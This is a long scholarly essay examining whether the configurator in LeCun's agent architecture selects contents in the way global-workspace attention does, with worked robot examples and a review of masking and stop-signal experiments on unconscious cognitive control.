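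LeCun's hierarchical planning could revise a subgoal, because the agent plans again after each action or short series of actions. The upper level might replace "key from the drawer" with "key from the jar". But then the planner has used the result to choose the next step, and the configurator at most converts that choice into settings. The configurator itself would meet the consultation requirement only if its own method of finding subgoals used what the modules had just returned. LeCun's description allows this, but he specifies no method, so it can't yet be tested.

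### What would make the robot stop searching?

A person absorbed in looking for a key still notices a smoke alarm. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report Baars's explanation that unconscious attention can bring a sufficiently important signal into the workspace even while someone concentrates on something else. When people try to follow one of two conversations, they can become conscious of parts of the other if those parts are important, emotional or relevant. Words they don't consciously hear can also affect how they understand an ambiguous word, such as "bank", in the conversation they are following, so specialised processes evidently keep working on unattended input.

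VanRullen and Kanai allow for such interruptions with a "master key" for strong or surprising inputs. In Shanahan's robot, any new visual stimulus overwrites the workspace, which makes the robot easy to interrupt but also easy to distract. A blinking lamp might keep interrupting it before it could work out which way to turn. A workspace therefore also needs a good rule for which inputs should interrupt it.

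LeCun describes no mechanism for interrupting a configured task. His agent could still react to some surprises, because it plans again after acting and has intrinsic cost terms for dangers such as fire. Suppose smoke rises near the box. If the robot continues, the cost term for an unopened box will be 0.2 and the term for danger 0.9. If it leaves, they will be 0.9 and 0.1. When both terms have a weight of 1, the total cost is 1.1 for continuing and 1.0 for leaving, so the robot leaves. When the weight on danger is only 0.5, the totals are 0.65 and 0.95, so it continues. The robot can therefore break off its task without any new action by the configurator, but only if the configurator gave danger enough weight beforehand and didn't prime perception so narrowly that it misses the smoke.

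The agent could also rely on a practised reaction, with a learned policy moving the arm away from heat while the planner works on the box. LeCun mentions that designers can also program a behaviour to start under specific conditions, but he considers this brittle and prefers to give the agent objectives.

These mechanisms are of little use for harmless but helpful surprises. If a colleague calls out that the key is in the jar, the call raises no danger term and triggers no reflex. In a workspace, the voice could enter because of its strength and immediately change the query. In LeCun's agent, it would help only if perception, while primed for small metal objects, still included speech in its estimate of the state.

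The agent's prediction error could fill this gap. When the agent acts without planning, it can compare the state it predicted with the one it then observes, and use the difference to improve the world model. LeCun also notes that animals pay special attention to perceptions that don't fit their model of the world, because these may mean danger or a chance to learn. He doesn't describe sending the prediction error to the configurator, but an engineer could do this and have the configurator widen perception whenever the error jumped. Dupoux and colleagues give System M a similar input, but for switching between ways of learning.

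After an interruption, the robot would also have to return to its task. The short-term memory would help, since it stores past states and their costs, including that the drawer was empty. But LeCun doesn't list the configurator's settings among its contents. If the configurator has replaced the settings for finding the key with settings for escaping the smoke, the robot needs some other record that it was looking for a key. The configurator might keep one, or the original instruction might still be available somewhere, but LeCun doesn't specify either.

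## Does a module that issues only settings select contents?

A configurator could update its settings at every moment and still never choose which contents the other modules receive. The argument that it falls short of workspace attention has three premises.

1. In global workspace theory, attention chooses among candidate contents for a limited shared store.
2. The configurator changes how the other modules compute.
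3. Changing how a module computes isn't the same as choosing among its results.
4. So the configurator doesn't do this part of attention's work.

The first premise is standard. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) defines attentional control as the policy for admitting relevant information to the workspace "at the exclusion of irrelevant information". The second premise is LeCun's own description.

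The third premise is the weak one. Issuing a setting isn't the same as selecting contents, but it could bring about a selection if some part of the agent does the selecting, just as turning up a thermostat heats a room if there is a boiler.

### A filter and a competition

A filter turns an input x into a state s by a rule that depends on the settings g:

s = f_g(x)

Selection means comparing several candidates, admitting the winner and keeping the others out. Suppose the robot is fastening a nut when an alarm goes off. Vision detects the nut with a strength of 0.6, and hearing picks up the alarm with a strength of 0.9. Because the configurator has prepared the robot for a visual task, it has set the gain on vision to 1 and the gain on the alarm to 0.1. Multiplying strength by gain gives 0.6 for the nut and 0.09 for the alarm.

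If the two signals compete for a single place, the nut signal gets it and the robot carries on. If the alarm then rises to 8, its product is 0.8, and it replaces the nut signal even though the gains have not changed. Without competition, both signals enter the state each time and are only rescaled.

| Rule | What enters with the alarm at 0.9 | What enters with the alarm at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale both signals | Nut at 0.6, alarm at 0.09 | Nut at 0.6, alarm at 0.8 |
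| Admit anything above 0.5 | Nut | Nut and alarm |
| Admit only the strongest | Nut | Alarm |

The threshold in the middle row can exclude a signal, but it applies to each signal separately. In a competition, one content displaces another. This happens only in the bottom row, where the louder alarm removes the nut even though neither the nut nor the settings have changed.

The formula for a filter allows for a competition, because the function f_g could be any rule, including "compare the products and return the largest". So when LeCun writes that the configurator modulates a module's parameters, he leaves open whether that module filters or selects. To find out, one has to look for a competition inside the agent.

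### Settings that bias a competition

Top-down attention in the brain may also work through settings. The gates in the 1998 simulation and the prefrontal signals in biased competition both change how strongly other areas respond. Maia and Cleeremans describe another example, Corchs and Deco's model of visual attention. In this model, one prefrontal area biases competition towards a location and another biases it towards an object. The competition itself takes place in visual areas, where representations inhibit one another. If this counts as attention, sending only settings doesn't disqualify the configurator.

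This defence works only if the agent has a competition that the settings can bias. LeCun's transformers have one, because their attention weights add up to 1, so more weight on the nut means less on the washer. The competition is soft, because the washer still contributes something. LeCun doesn't describe a competition between what the robot sees and what it hears, and the state that his perception module estimates can include both the nut and the alarm.

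LeCun also leaves out a mechanism for the Necker cube, one of the best-known cases of competing contents. People see this line drawing of a cube in two orientations by turns, much as the two images alternate in binocular rivalry, and LeCun notes that they switch between such interpretations spontaneously. In his design, each interpretation would be a different value of the latent variable z, but he says he does not describe how the system would explore these values systematically. He has the actor try them out, so even if someone added such a mechanism, the configurator might have no part in it.

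### Does priming perception already select?

One could reply that selection happens earlier, when the configurator primes perception to extract what is relevant to the task. If the washers never enter the state, something has surely excluded them.

In ConfigWM, which adapts its perception to a text query, a setting can select contents. Shen and colleagues trained a decoder to turn the model's internal states back into pictures, then gave the model the same cluttered image with different colour queries. Each time, the decoder drew the block the query named, along with the pusher and the goal, and left out most of the other blocks. The decoder never received the query, so the difference must have been in the states.

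*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* defines attention mostly as a policy that admits relevant information and excludes the rest. Priming perception comes close to meeting this definition. But the query "red block" may exclude a blue block because it is blue, whether or not a red block is competing with it. A relevance filter also can't choose between relevant things when there are more of them than places. A slipping nut and a fire alarm both matter to the robot, so a filter that correctly classifies them as relevant will admit both.

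The perception module in LeCun's architecture would also leave out details because of its training. He proposes training the encoder and the world model together so that the representations are easy to predict, which teaches the encoder to drop unpredictable details, such as the flicker of light on the bench. Training determines what is dropped, regardless of which other contents are present at the time.

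Priming would amount to selection if the state had too little room for all the relevant contents. LeCun describes priming for relevant contents but sets no such limit, since his memory can have an entry for every object. On this point, the state's large capacity is a bigger obstacle to selection than the fact that the configurator sends settings. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't think a workspace has to be small, but even they require contents to compete for entry.

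### Gates, and what opens them

A gain of 0 would keep the alarm out however loud it became. LeCun says that the configurator can route signals and activate sub-networks. Dupoux and colleagues, including LeCun, go further with System M, a controller for learning that would select inputs through settings alone, without handling the data it routes. They list "input selection" as one of the three kinds of control it should provide. Their examples from nature include infants' preference for faces and the way people give less weight to a sense that is currently unreliable.

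Whether a gate selects contents depends on when and why it closes. A person who leaves her phone at home misses every call, but she hasn't compared the calls and chosen among them. Likewise, a configurator that shuts off hearing at the start of a visual task blocks every sound without comparing the sounds and choosing among them.

Now suppose the configurator receives the products 0.6 and 0.8 while the alarm is sounding. It compares them, closes the gate for vision and opens the one for hearing. It sends only the settings (0, 1), but it has chosen which content gets through, much as a telephone operator chooses which caller to connect without repeating what either caller says.

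The third premise is therefore false as a general rule. A module that issues only settings can select contents if it compares the candidates as they arrive and admitting one keeps the others out. LeCun doesn't say that the configurator receives the strengths of rival contents, that it responds when those strengths change, or that opening one path closes another.

### How much does the controller need to know?

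The operator still needs some information about the calls. System M could infer from a jump in prediction error that the microphone had picked up something unexpected. Suppose, though, that two colleagues speak to the robot equally loudly and equally unexpectedly, one to say that the screw is cracked and the other to talk about lunch. If the controller receives only measures of loudness and surprise, it can't choose between the two remarks.

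Some part of the robot has to understand both remarks well enough to tell which one matters. That part could be the hearing module, which would send the controller a relevance score for each remark. The controller could then choose between them without understanding or storing either. This fits Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's conditions, which don't mention a controller that holds the contents. It also fits the traditional comparison of the workspace to a theatre. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) describes an executive function as the director who points the spotlight, and a director doesn't have to appear on stage.

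However, influencing the outcome can't be enough. Maia and Cleeremans point out that, in a sense, every input to a brain area biases the competition there. A brighter lamp over the bench would help the nut win, but nobody would call the lamp a form of attention. Top-down attention differs from the lamp because its influence depends on the system's goals or current contents. The configurator meets this requirement for goals, since it sets up the modules for a task. Whether its influence also depends on current contents depends on how often it acts, which LeCun leaves open.

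A looser approach would be to look for a part that connects all the others. *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (2026) searches a network for a group of units whose states can be influenced by the rest of the network and can affect it in turn. The configurator might do well by this measure, because it takes input from every other module and changes four of them. But a part can have this two-way influence without making contents compete, so a good result wouldn't show that the configurator selects contents.

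### Selection by several modules together

The argument also assumes that one module has to do all the selecting. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* suggests otherwise. The Common Model outlines the main parts that many computer models of the mind share, such as working memory, perception and motor control. The paper identifies the workspace with working memory, where each connected module has a buffer and a separate competition determines what goes into each buffer. If selection can be spread out like this, the configurator and the modules it configures may select contents together.

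Planning in LeCun's agent is a clear case of biased competition, because the configurator's weights on the cost can decide which of the actor's plans wins. But the competition is only among plans. The winning actions go to the motors, and LeCun describes no step that makes the winning plan available to perception and the other modules. The alarm can affect which plan wins, but it isn't a candidate that could replace the nut.

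Representations in the short-term memory compete when a formula turns their scores into weights, a step LeCun calls "competitive normalization". Suppose the entries for the nut and the alarm score 0.6 and 0.09. With LeCun's constant γ set to 1, their weights are 0.47 and 0.28. If the alarm's score rises to 0.8, the weights become 0.36 and 0.44. The nut loses weight although its own score hasn't changed, so the alarm has partly displaced it.

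He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, built almost the same competition into a small language model with a workspace. The model's modules write messages that compete with one another and with an empty option called NULL, and every module receives a weighted mixture of them. In LeCun's formula, γ serves as the empty option. His agent therefore contains the mathematics of a workspace competition, but he doesn't connect it with the configurator.

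It's also debatable whether retrieval from memory is the right kind of competition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a similar case, the language agents that Park and colleagues built to live in a simulated town. These agents write everything they observe into one long memory, and only the entries that rank highly enough affect the next decision. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call this a bottleneck "of sorts" but conclude that the agents don't meet their condition, because everything enters the memory without competing.

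By that standard, LeCun's memory doesn't meet the condition either. Even if the long memory is treated as one of the modules supplying a workspace, the retrieved entries don't qualify as that workspace. They would have to reach the other modules, and LeCun's memory returns them only to the module that queried it.

### Are subgoals settings or contents?

The argument has treated everything the configurator sends as a setting, but this is doubtful for subgoals. The cost weights (0, 1) mean nothing outside the cost module, whereas a token for the subgoal "nut on screw" represents a state of the world. Both the critic and perception could therefore use the token, and perception could use it, for example, to look for the screw's thread.

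The targets in LeCun's hierarchical planner are also both settings and contents. The upper level sends the lower level a condition to meet, and he compares this to a servomechanism, a device that moves towards a target by reducing the squared distance to it. If the gripper is at 2 cm and the target is 5 cm, the cost is (5 − 2)² = 9. The number 5 is a content because it represents a position, and a setting because changing it would change how the cost module scores positions.

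Experiments by He and Wu show that a content can have its effect in this way. One module in their model tracks who holds each object, and another tracks where each person is. In the first input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The researchers ran the model on the first input and asked where the football was, but replaced the first module's message with the one it had produced for the second input.

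If the message had no effect on the receiving module, the answer would have been "room". If the module had only passed on an answer worked out elsewhere, it would have been "kitchen". A third kind of answer, "hospital" in this example, combines the information that Bill has the ball with the receiving module's own information about where Bill is. Four trained models gave this third kind of answer in 97% of the test cases, compared with 0.4% without the swap.

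He and Wu then looked at how the message worked. It changed the query the receiver used to search its own memory, so that the receiver looked up Bill's record instead of Jeff's. When they kept the swapped message but restored the original queries, the original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Changing only the queries, with the original message in place, reproduced the effect of the swap in 2,047 cases. The message about Bill was a content, and it worked almost entirely by changing how another module processed its own information.

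A subgoal token can therefore be a content even though it configures the module that receives it. That alone doesn't show that the configurator selects it. When the alarm sounds, the robot might finish fastening the nut, look for the source of the noise or leave the room. If the configurator compared these goals and sent a token for one of them to all four modules, it would be selecting a content and nearly broadcasting it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report Baars's similar idea that a conscious goal recruits unconscious processes to carry it out unless a conflicting goal stops it.

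LeCun doesn't specify how the configurator chooses subgoals or whether the modules would receive the same token, so the argument for a shortfall can't show that the configurator never selects goals. The argument is stronger for contents like the sound of the alarm, which might affect the configurator's choice of goal without becoming available to the other modules.

### What would turn configuration into selection?

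The agent would need only a store too small to hold all its modules' outputs, and a competition to enter it. Each module would attach a strength to its output, the configurator would supply a gain for each output, and the output with the largest product of strength and gain would enter the store. The configurator could still send only settings.

LeCun's formula for memory could run this competition if the agent first multiplied the scores by a large number. In the example above, scores of 0.6 for the nut and 0.8 for the alarm produced a blend, with weights of 0.36 and 0.44. Multiplying both scores by 20 changes the weights to 0.02 and 0.98, so the alarm almost completely excludes the nut. A larger γ would leave the store nearly empty when every candidate is weak.

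The agent also needs a rule for how long the winner stays. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest a "refresh function" that rescores the current contents and drops those that fall below some threshold, such as the median score of the new arrivals. Suppose the nut is in the store with a score of 0.6. If the new arrivals score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, their median is 0.3 and the nut stays. If they score 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, their median is 0.8 and the nut is dropped.

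These changes would let the agent select contents, but a global workspace also has to make the selected contents available to the other modules. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021) describes a network in which only the active specialists write to a shared workspace. LeCun's configurator can already activate sub-networks, so it could decide which specialists write, but his design lacks a shared workspace.

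The store would work best as an addition to the agent's existing state. If the world model received only the winning content, the robot might attend to the alarm and lose the information that a colleague's hand was next to the gripper. With both, the world model could still use the full state to predict collisions, while the small store would determine what all the modules worked on together.

Other models besides LeCun's also lack competition. *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace* (2023) presents a model with only two kinds of input and describes competition between them as unnecessary there, but important to examine in later work. One version of He and Wu's model always gives the four modules and the empty option a weight of one fifth each, so it broadcasts without selecting. A configurator that opened gates to choose among percepts could select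 them even if it broadcast nothing.

### An intervention test

An experimenter could test a working agent for selection directly by giving the robot one task, freezing the configurator's settings and keeping the nut in view. She would then make the alarm louder in steps and record what the other modules receive. Suppose the nut's signal has a strength of 0.6 and a gain of 1, and the alarm's has a gain of 0.1. A competition would switch from the nut to the alarm when the alarm's strength passed 6, since 6 × 0.1 = 0.6. In a filter that only rescales, the alarm's signal would grow while the nut's stayed the same.

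This version of the test would miss a configurator that selects by opening and closing gates, because freezing the settings also freezes the gates. The experimenter would therefore have to repeat the test on the same task with the configurator free to respond.

| Settings frozen | Settings free | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm displaces the nut | The alarm displaces the nut | The modules hold a competition, which the settings may bias |
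| Both remain | The alarm displaces the nut | The configurator selects through its settings |
| Both remain | Both remain | The agent filters without selecting |

Another check is to remove the nut. In a competition, the next strongest candidate should take the nut's place, unless it is too weak to enter at all. A filter set to admit only nuts would leave the place empty.

Shen and colleagues ran something close to the first half of the test on ConfigWM. They kept the query the same while adding up to eight moving distractors, and the information about the target hardly changed. This shows that a fixed setting can keep distractors out. It doesn't show whether a strong enough distractor could get in, because they varied the number of distractors and not their strength. The target was also present throughout, so no distractor had a chance to take its place.

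Even if the alarm displaced the nut, the other modules might not use the message about the alarm. In one of the workspace models that He and Wu trained, the broadcast went almost unused. The experimenter could test whether the modules use the message by replacing it with one about a doorbell. If they do use it, the actor should plan a different route and the cost module should give a different score, each using the information it already has.

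In the agent LeCun describes, a louder alarm could change which plan the agent chooses and could reduce the weight given to the nut when a module queries the memory. But he describes no mechanism by which the alarm would displace the nut from the state that the other modules receive.

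## In humans, does executive control require or produce conscious contents?

A signal that people never consciously see can make them start preparing for a task or holding back a movement, so executive control doesn't always need a conscious trigger. But unseen signals have small effects, and in one experiment people could carry out two mental operations in a row only if they saw the number they were working on.

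These findings matter for LeCun's design because humans have executive control and, if Baars and Dehaene are right, a global workspace. If the two always worked together, an agent's having a configurator would be some evidence that it also had a workspace.

### Baars's contexts

In Baars's theory, contexts exert a kind of unconscious control by shaping what a person is conscious of. Each context is a lasting group of specialised processes. One of Baars's examples is the Ames room, which has slanting walls but looks rectangular from a certain spot. Viewers assume without noticing that the corners are square, so they see a person shrink or grow while walking from one corner to the other.

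Contexts can be goals as well as expectations. Someone with a word on the tip of her tongue is looking for something definite, since she rejects wrong words at once. Yet nothing she is conscious of represents the missing word. Baars calls the intention that guides her search a goal context. Goal contexts form hierarchies. The goal of catching a train may govern the goal of finding the keys, and a person looking under a newspaper for them may not be thinking of either goal.

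The configurator resembles a goal context much more than it resembles the workspace. Like a goal context, it prepares other processes for a purpose and doesn't have to broadcast anything to do so. A world model configured for indoor scenes could even contain the assumption about square corners.

Baars's contexts differ from LeCun's configurator in two ways. A context is a coalition that specialists form among themselves, whereas the configurator is a permanent module. Contexts also depend on the workspace. Hearing an instruction can set up a new context, and a context that turns out to be wrong can become conscious, as when someone expects another stair and her foot hits the floor. LeCun's agent has no broadcast through which a surprise could recruit a new coalition. Baars describes how settings could serve a workspace, but he never suggests that they could replace it.

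### What a controller sends and what it holds

Psychologists developed their main models of executive control largely apart from workspace theory. In Donald Norman and Tim Shallice's 1980 model, everyday routines such as making tea exist as schemas, which compete to control behaviour, mostly without supervision. When a situation is new or dangerous, or when a habit would be a mistake, a "supervisory attentional system" influences which schema wins by strengthening one and inhibiting others, but it does not carry out the action itself.

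Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's 1974 model of working memory has a central executive that directs attention between two stores, one for speech sounds and one for visual and spatial information. Baddeley later modeled the executive on Norman and Shallice's supervisor and gave it no storage of its own. In 2000 he added an "episodic buffer", a small store that combines information from several sources, and linked it to conscious awareness. His model comes closest to an agent with both a configurator and a workspace, because one part directs attention and another holds what the person is thinking about.

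In Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen's 2001 theory, patterns of activity in the prefrontal cortex represent goals and the means of reaching them. These patterns send bias signals that guide activity elsewhere in the brain, much as a railway operator sets the points to direct a train.

| Model | What the controller sends | Where the contents are |
|---|---|---|
| Norman and Shallice | Support or inhibition for schemas | In the schemas and specialised systems |
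| Baddeley, from 2000 | Directions for attention | In separate stores |
| Miller and Cohen | Bias signals | The goal is in the controller, and percepts are mostly elsewhere |
| LeCun | Parameters, gates, tokens and cost weights | In the estimated state and the memory |

LeCun's cost weights fit the first row best, while a token for the subgoal "nut on screw" fits the third.

Even a controller that holds a goal may not be conscious of it. Maia and Cleeremans distinguish knowledge stored in the connections between neurons from representations in their current activity. They propose that only active representations can become conscious, and that being active isn't enough. Fluent speakers, for example, use the grammar stored in their connections but can hardly list its rules. On this view, a goal that prefrontal neurons keep active could become conscious, but a changed weight in a visual filter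 could not.

Control and consciousness tend to rise and fall together. In *Qu'est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux*, Dehaene recalls William James's remark that consciousness is intense when nerve processes are "hesitant" and minimal in habitual action. Early brain scans by Michael Posner and Marcus Raichle similarly showed strong prefrontal activity that disappeared once a task became automatic. But a new task makes people both more conscious and more careful, so this correlation can't show whether control needs consciousness. To separate the two, researchers have to trigger control with something people can't see.

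### Preparing for a task because of an unseen cue

Researchers can mask a brief image, or hide it, by showing another image just before or after it. Lau and Passingham (2007) used masking in *Unconscious Activation of the Cognitive Control System in the Human Prefrontal Cortex* to test whether an unseen cue could prepare people for the wrong task.

Volunteers judged either the sound or the meaning of a word. Before each word, a square or a diamond indicated which judgement to make. Just before this instruction, a smaller square or diamond appeared, which matched the instruction on half the trials and indicated the other task on the other half. The volunteers identified the small shape no better than chance when it came 83 milliseconds before the large one, but did better when the interval was 16 milliseconds.

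Volunteers were slower and less accurate when shown a conflicting shape that they couldn't identify. Brain areas used for the task they had been told to do became less active, and areas used for the other task became more active. This suggests that the volunteers had begun to prepare for the wrong task and weren't merely distracted. The effect was associated with activity in the middle part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region that most accounts of executive control emphasise.

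An unseen cue can therefore change a person's task set, which is roughly what the configurator changes in LeCun's agent. But the study was small, with 12 people scanned and the data of two discarded. In *What You Set Is Not What You See*, a review of the study, Leonard and Chiu point out that no shape was neutral, so it is unclear whether matching cues helped or the whole effect came from conflicting ones. The prefrontal activity might reflect the conflict between the two shapes. The volunteers were also watching for squares and diamonds, so the unseen ones may have had an effect only because attention was prepared for them.

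Lau and Passingham found a stronger effect when the small shape was harder to see, but in that condition the shape also had 67 milliseconds longer to take effect before the real instruction appeared. The extra time alone could explain the difference.

The volunteers also knew what squares and diamonds meant, because the experimenters had told them. Dehaene and Naccache had predicted in 2001 that a conscious instruction could change how the brain processes unseen stimuli. *The Flexibility of Nonconsciously Deployed Cognitive Processes* describes how Dehaene and colleagues apply this idea to an earlier experiment, in which people judged whether a number was larger or smaller than 5. They answered faster when an unseen number was on the same side of 5 as the number they were judging. On this account, people consciously prepare a chain of processes for the numbers they expect to see, and the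 same chain processes the unseen number.

If this also explains Lau and Passingham's result, the unseen square only triggered a setting that the volunteers had learned consciously. The setting doesn't have to be an old habit, though. In *The Flexible Nature of Unconscious Cognition*, the shape that meant "don't respond" changed from trial to trial, and an unseen shape with that meaning still made people hold back more often, although they had to keep updating the rule themselves.

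### Stopping without seeing why

Stopping a movement that is already under way looks like a harder test of control. In an experiment reported in *Dissociable Brain Mechanisms Underlying the Conscious and Unconscious Control of Behavior*, by van Gaal, Lamme and colleagues, students pressed a button to show which way an arrow pointed. A word followed shortly after the arrow, either "stop", which told them not to press, or a control word such as "bluf", which they could ignore. On half the trials, strings of letters shown after the word made it invisible.

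The experimenters kept adjusting the delay before the word so that students stopped on about half the trials with a visible signal. Invisible signals almost never stopped them but did slow them. In the second session, the slower half of their responses took about 26 milliseconds longer after an invisible "stop" than after an invisible control word, while the faster half took only about 4 milliseconds longer. One would expect this if a stopping process had begun but usually came too late, since it has more time to affect a slow response.

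Scalp electrodes recorded two waves that researchers associate with stopping. The N2 comes first and seems to reflect the start of inhibition. The P3 follows and is one of the late waves that workspace theorists have used as a marker of ignition. The table shows how much larger each wave was after "stop" than after a control word.

| Measure | Visible signal | Invisible signal |
|---|---|---|
| Responses withheld after "stop", second session | 54.5% | 0.14% |
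| N2, peak difference at the front of the head | 2.72 microvolts | 2.30 microvolts |
| P3, peak difference | 8.86 microvolts | 0.99 microvolts |
| P3, duration of the difference | 281 milliseconds | 58 milliseconds |

The invisible signal produced an N2 nearly as large as the visible signal's, but a P3 only about a ninth as large. Van Gaal and colleagues conclude that the unseen word reached the frontal cortex and partly activated the network for stopping, but without the widespread, lasting activity that full control probably needs. Dehaene agrees, calling such effects "minuscule" and attributing them to failed ignition, in which a small burst of prefrontal activity dies away.

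The comparison isn't quite fair, however. For visible signals, the researchers used trials on which the students had stopped. For invisible signals, they had to use trials on which the students had pressed the button, because there were hardly any others. Some of the difference in the P3 may therefore come from stopping rather than seeing the signal.

It's also hard to prove that the students saw nothing. Van Gaal and colleagues tested 19 of them and excluded four who could tell the masked words apart. The remaining 15 chose the right word 52.4% of the time over 192 trials each. None of them did significantly better than chance, but over all 2,880 trials the group's score is about two and a half standard errors above 50%. The group may have seen a little, but that probably doesn't explain the slowing, because students with higher scores didn't slow down reliably more, and in a simpler test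 nobody reported a masked "stop".

Other experiments also suggest that unseen stimuli can engage some control processes. The review *Consciousness and cognitive control* reports that in an earlier version of the stopping task, invisible signals sometimes stopped a response completely. Brain scans in *Unconscious activation of the prefrontal no-go network* show that unseen signals not to respond can reach the inferior frontal cortex, and that people with more activity in the stopping network slowed down more. *Comparing the Neural Correlates of Conscious and Unconscious Conflict Control* used a Stroop task with visible and invisible words. Visible conflict activated a broad network of frontal and parietal areas, while invisible conflict activated only a small part of it.

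Horga and Maia (2012), in *Conscious and unconscious processes in cognitive control*, suggest that the same brain systems carry out both conscious and unconscious control, and that the two differ mostly in the quality of the representations these systems receive. If so, an unseen signal is weak input to the same controller that handles seen ones.

An unseen word could trigger a prepared reaction, but one result suggests that unseen signals don't help people adjust their strategy. After failing to stop for a visible signal, students responded more slowly on the next trial, by 27 milliseconds in the first session and 15 in the second. They didn't slow down after failing to stop for an invisible signal.

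### Two operations in a row

In 2009, Jérôme Sackur and Dehaene tested whether people can pass the result of one unconscious operation to another. They asked people to add 2 to a digit, or subtract 2 from it, and then say whether the result was larger or smaller than 5. If the digit is 4 and the rule is "add 2", the correct answer is "larger", but someone who skips the addition and compares 4 with 5 will answer "smaller".

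People had difficulty keeping the steps in order even when the digits were visible. They began the comparison before finishing the addition, and at first they compared the original digit. To get the right answer, they had to replace the 4 with the 6.

People did better than chance at either operation alone when the digits were masked, but they could do the two in sequence only when they saw the digit. Workspace theory explains this well, since the workspace would hold the 6 and make it available to the process that compares numbers.

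*How Awareness Changes the Relative Weights of Evidence During Human Decision-Making* offers a simpler explanation. A masked digit may provide so little evidence that the first operation never finishes, so the second has no input. The same chain of operations could be in place whether or not people see the digit.

A rough calculation shows how serious this objection is. Suppose each step has two possible outcomes, people get each step right 60% of the time, and two errors cancel out. People would then get the whole chain right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). Telling 52% from chance takes about 25 times as many trials as telling 60% from chance, so an unconscious chain could exist and be almost impossible to detect. A better test would need unseen digits that people process very accurately in a single step, but masking makes those hard to produce.

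Some researchers also claim that people can combine two unseen numbers. *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* describes such studies, including some on arithmetic. Even if this claim is right, adding two unseen numbers may be a single, well-practised operation with two inputs. Sackur and Dehaene's task differs because the output of one operation must become the input of another, in a combination participants have only just learned.

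*No Selective Attentional Shift despite Prefrontal Activation during a Working-Memory Task* found a similar limit in memory. People could briefly remember an unseen target if it appeared where a cue had led them to expect it, and their prefrontal cortex became more active. If it appeared elsewhere, their performance fell to chance, and the scans showed no sign that attention had moved to the new place. People could use an attentional setting already in place to remember the unseen target, but the target couldn't change that setting. A robot with the same limit would recognise a key in the drawer it was already searching but fail to turn towards one in a jar.

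### Attention without awareness, and awareness without attention

Attention can affect stimuli that never become conscious. Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene (2002) showed people an unseen number 100 milliseconds before a visible one. The unseen number affected responses only when people could predict when the visible one would come, so attention to that moment had evidently boosted a number they didn't see. Robert Kentridge and colleagues found something similar in GY, a man who had lost conscious vision in part of his visual field. Cues that directed his attention to a place in his blind field helped him respond faster to targets there, though he said he didn't see the targets.

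Ansorge, Kunde and Kiefer (2014) review many masking experiments and conclude that unconscious processing adapts flexibly to people's current goals. This is good evidence that attention isn't sufficient for awareness.

Whether people can be aware of something without attending to it is much more controversial. Christof Koch and Naotsugu Tsuchiya argued in 2007 that they can, partly because people busy with a demanding task at the centre of their vision can still tell whether a photograph at the edge contains an animal. The usual objection is that the central task leaves some attention free. Dehaene cites a 2012 review by Michael Cohen and colleagues, which found no stimulus that people still consciously perceive when another task is demanding enough. For example, people tracking moving dots often miss an image in plain view, and Dehaene suspects that those who notice it have briefly stopped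 tracking.

The disagreement is partly about what "aware" means. Supporters of recurrent processing theory, who place experience in feedback loops within sensory areas, can say that people experience the missed image but can't report it. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, by Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, lists attention as necessary for consciousness in the neuronal workspace theory but not in recurrent processing theory or integrated information theory. The evidence that attention is necessary is fairly strong for conscious access, which is the sense of "aware" that matters for a workspace.

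Dehaene describes attention as a pyramid of selection processes, of which only the top one admits a content to the workspace. A configurator that primes a robot's vision for hexagonal shapes could be doing the work of the lower levels, which in humans can favour one unseen stimulus over another. A robot with only those lower levels would attend to things without making any of them globally available.

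### What does the prefrontal cortex contain?

LeCun compares the configurator to parts of the prefrontal cortex, so it matters whether this region only controls other areas or also represents what a person sees. Workspace theorists predict that it does both. In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a large test of this prediction in *Nature*. The study also tested integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. Supporters of this theory and of the neuronal workspace theory had agreed in advance on results that would count against each.

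The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people with magnetic resonance imaging, magnetoencephalography or electrodes inside the skull. The participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols, which stayed in plain view for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

Activity in the prefrontal cortex carried information about the picture's category, such as face or object, even when the category didn't matter for the task. This is hard to explain if the region only sends settings for the current task. But the researchers found only limited evidence that the region carried information about other features participants could plainly see, such as which way a face was turned. They also found little sign of the second ignition that workspace theorists had predicted would occur when the picture disappeared. Integrated information theory did no better overall, since the lasting synchrony its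 supporters expected at the back of the brain didn't appear.

In his 2025–26 course, Dehaene still predicts that workspace activity, including that of prefrontal neurons, contains a complete code for whatever a person is conscious of, even when she doesn't report it. In the debate paper, he adds that equating the theory with claims about prefrontal areas is a common error, because the neurons that code for a content are also spread over parietal and other areas. He also limits the claim about fine detail to whatever is in the focus of attention.

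These qualifications could explain the missing results. The participants had little reason to attend to the angle of a face or to when it vanished, and the recordings may have been too coarse to detect a sparse code. But the theory becomes hard to test if researchers treat every content missing from the recordings as unattended, so future experiments would need to measure attention separately. Dehaene does say that evidence of someone being conscious of two incompatible contents at once would challenge the theory.

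The prefrontal cortex may be able to adjust attention without consciousness. *Anterior Prefrontal Contributions to Implicit Attention Control* describes prefrontal activity when people change their attentional settings without meaning to, and mentions the objection that damage to this region doesn't typically impair conscious perception. Mashour and colleagues reply to such objections by treating the region as one important hub among several. So activity in the prefrontal cortex, the brain's nearest counterpart to a configurator, is a poor guide to whether anything has become conscious.

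### From a controller to a workspace

If a robot switched its perception from nuts to screws when a light flashed, that would not be good evidence that it had a workspace, because Lau and Passingham's volunteers began a similar switch in response to a shape they couldn't identify. But the experiments don't show that a controller can work without any workspace, since all the participants were awake and had learned what the signals meant through conscious instruction. LeCun's agent would need some other way to learn which settings go with which task.

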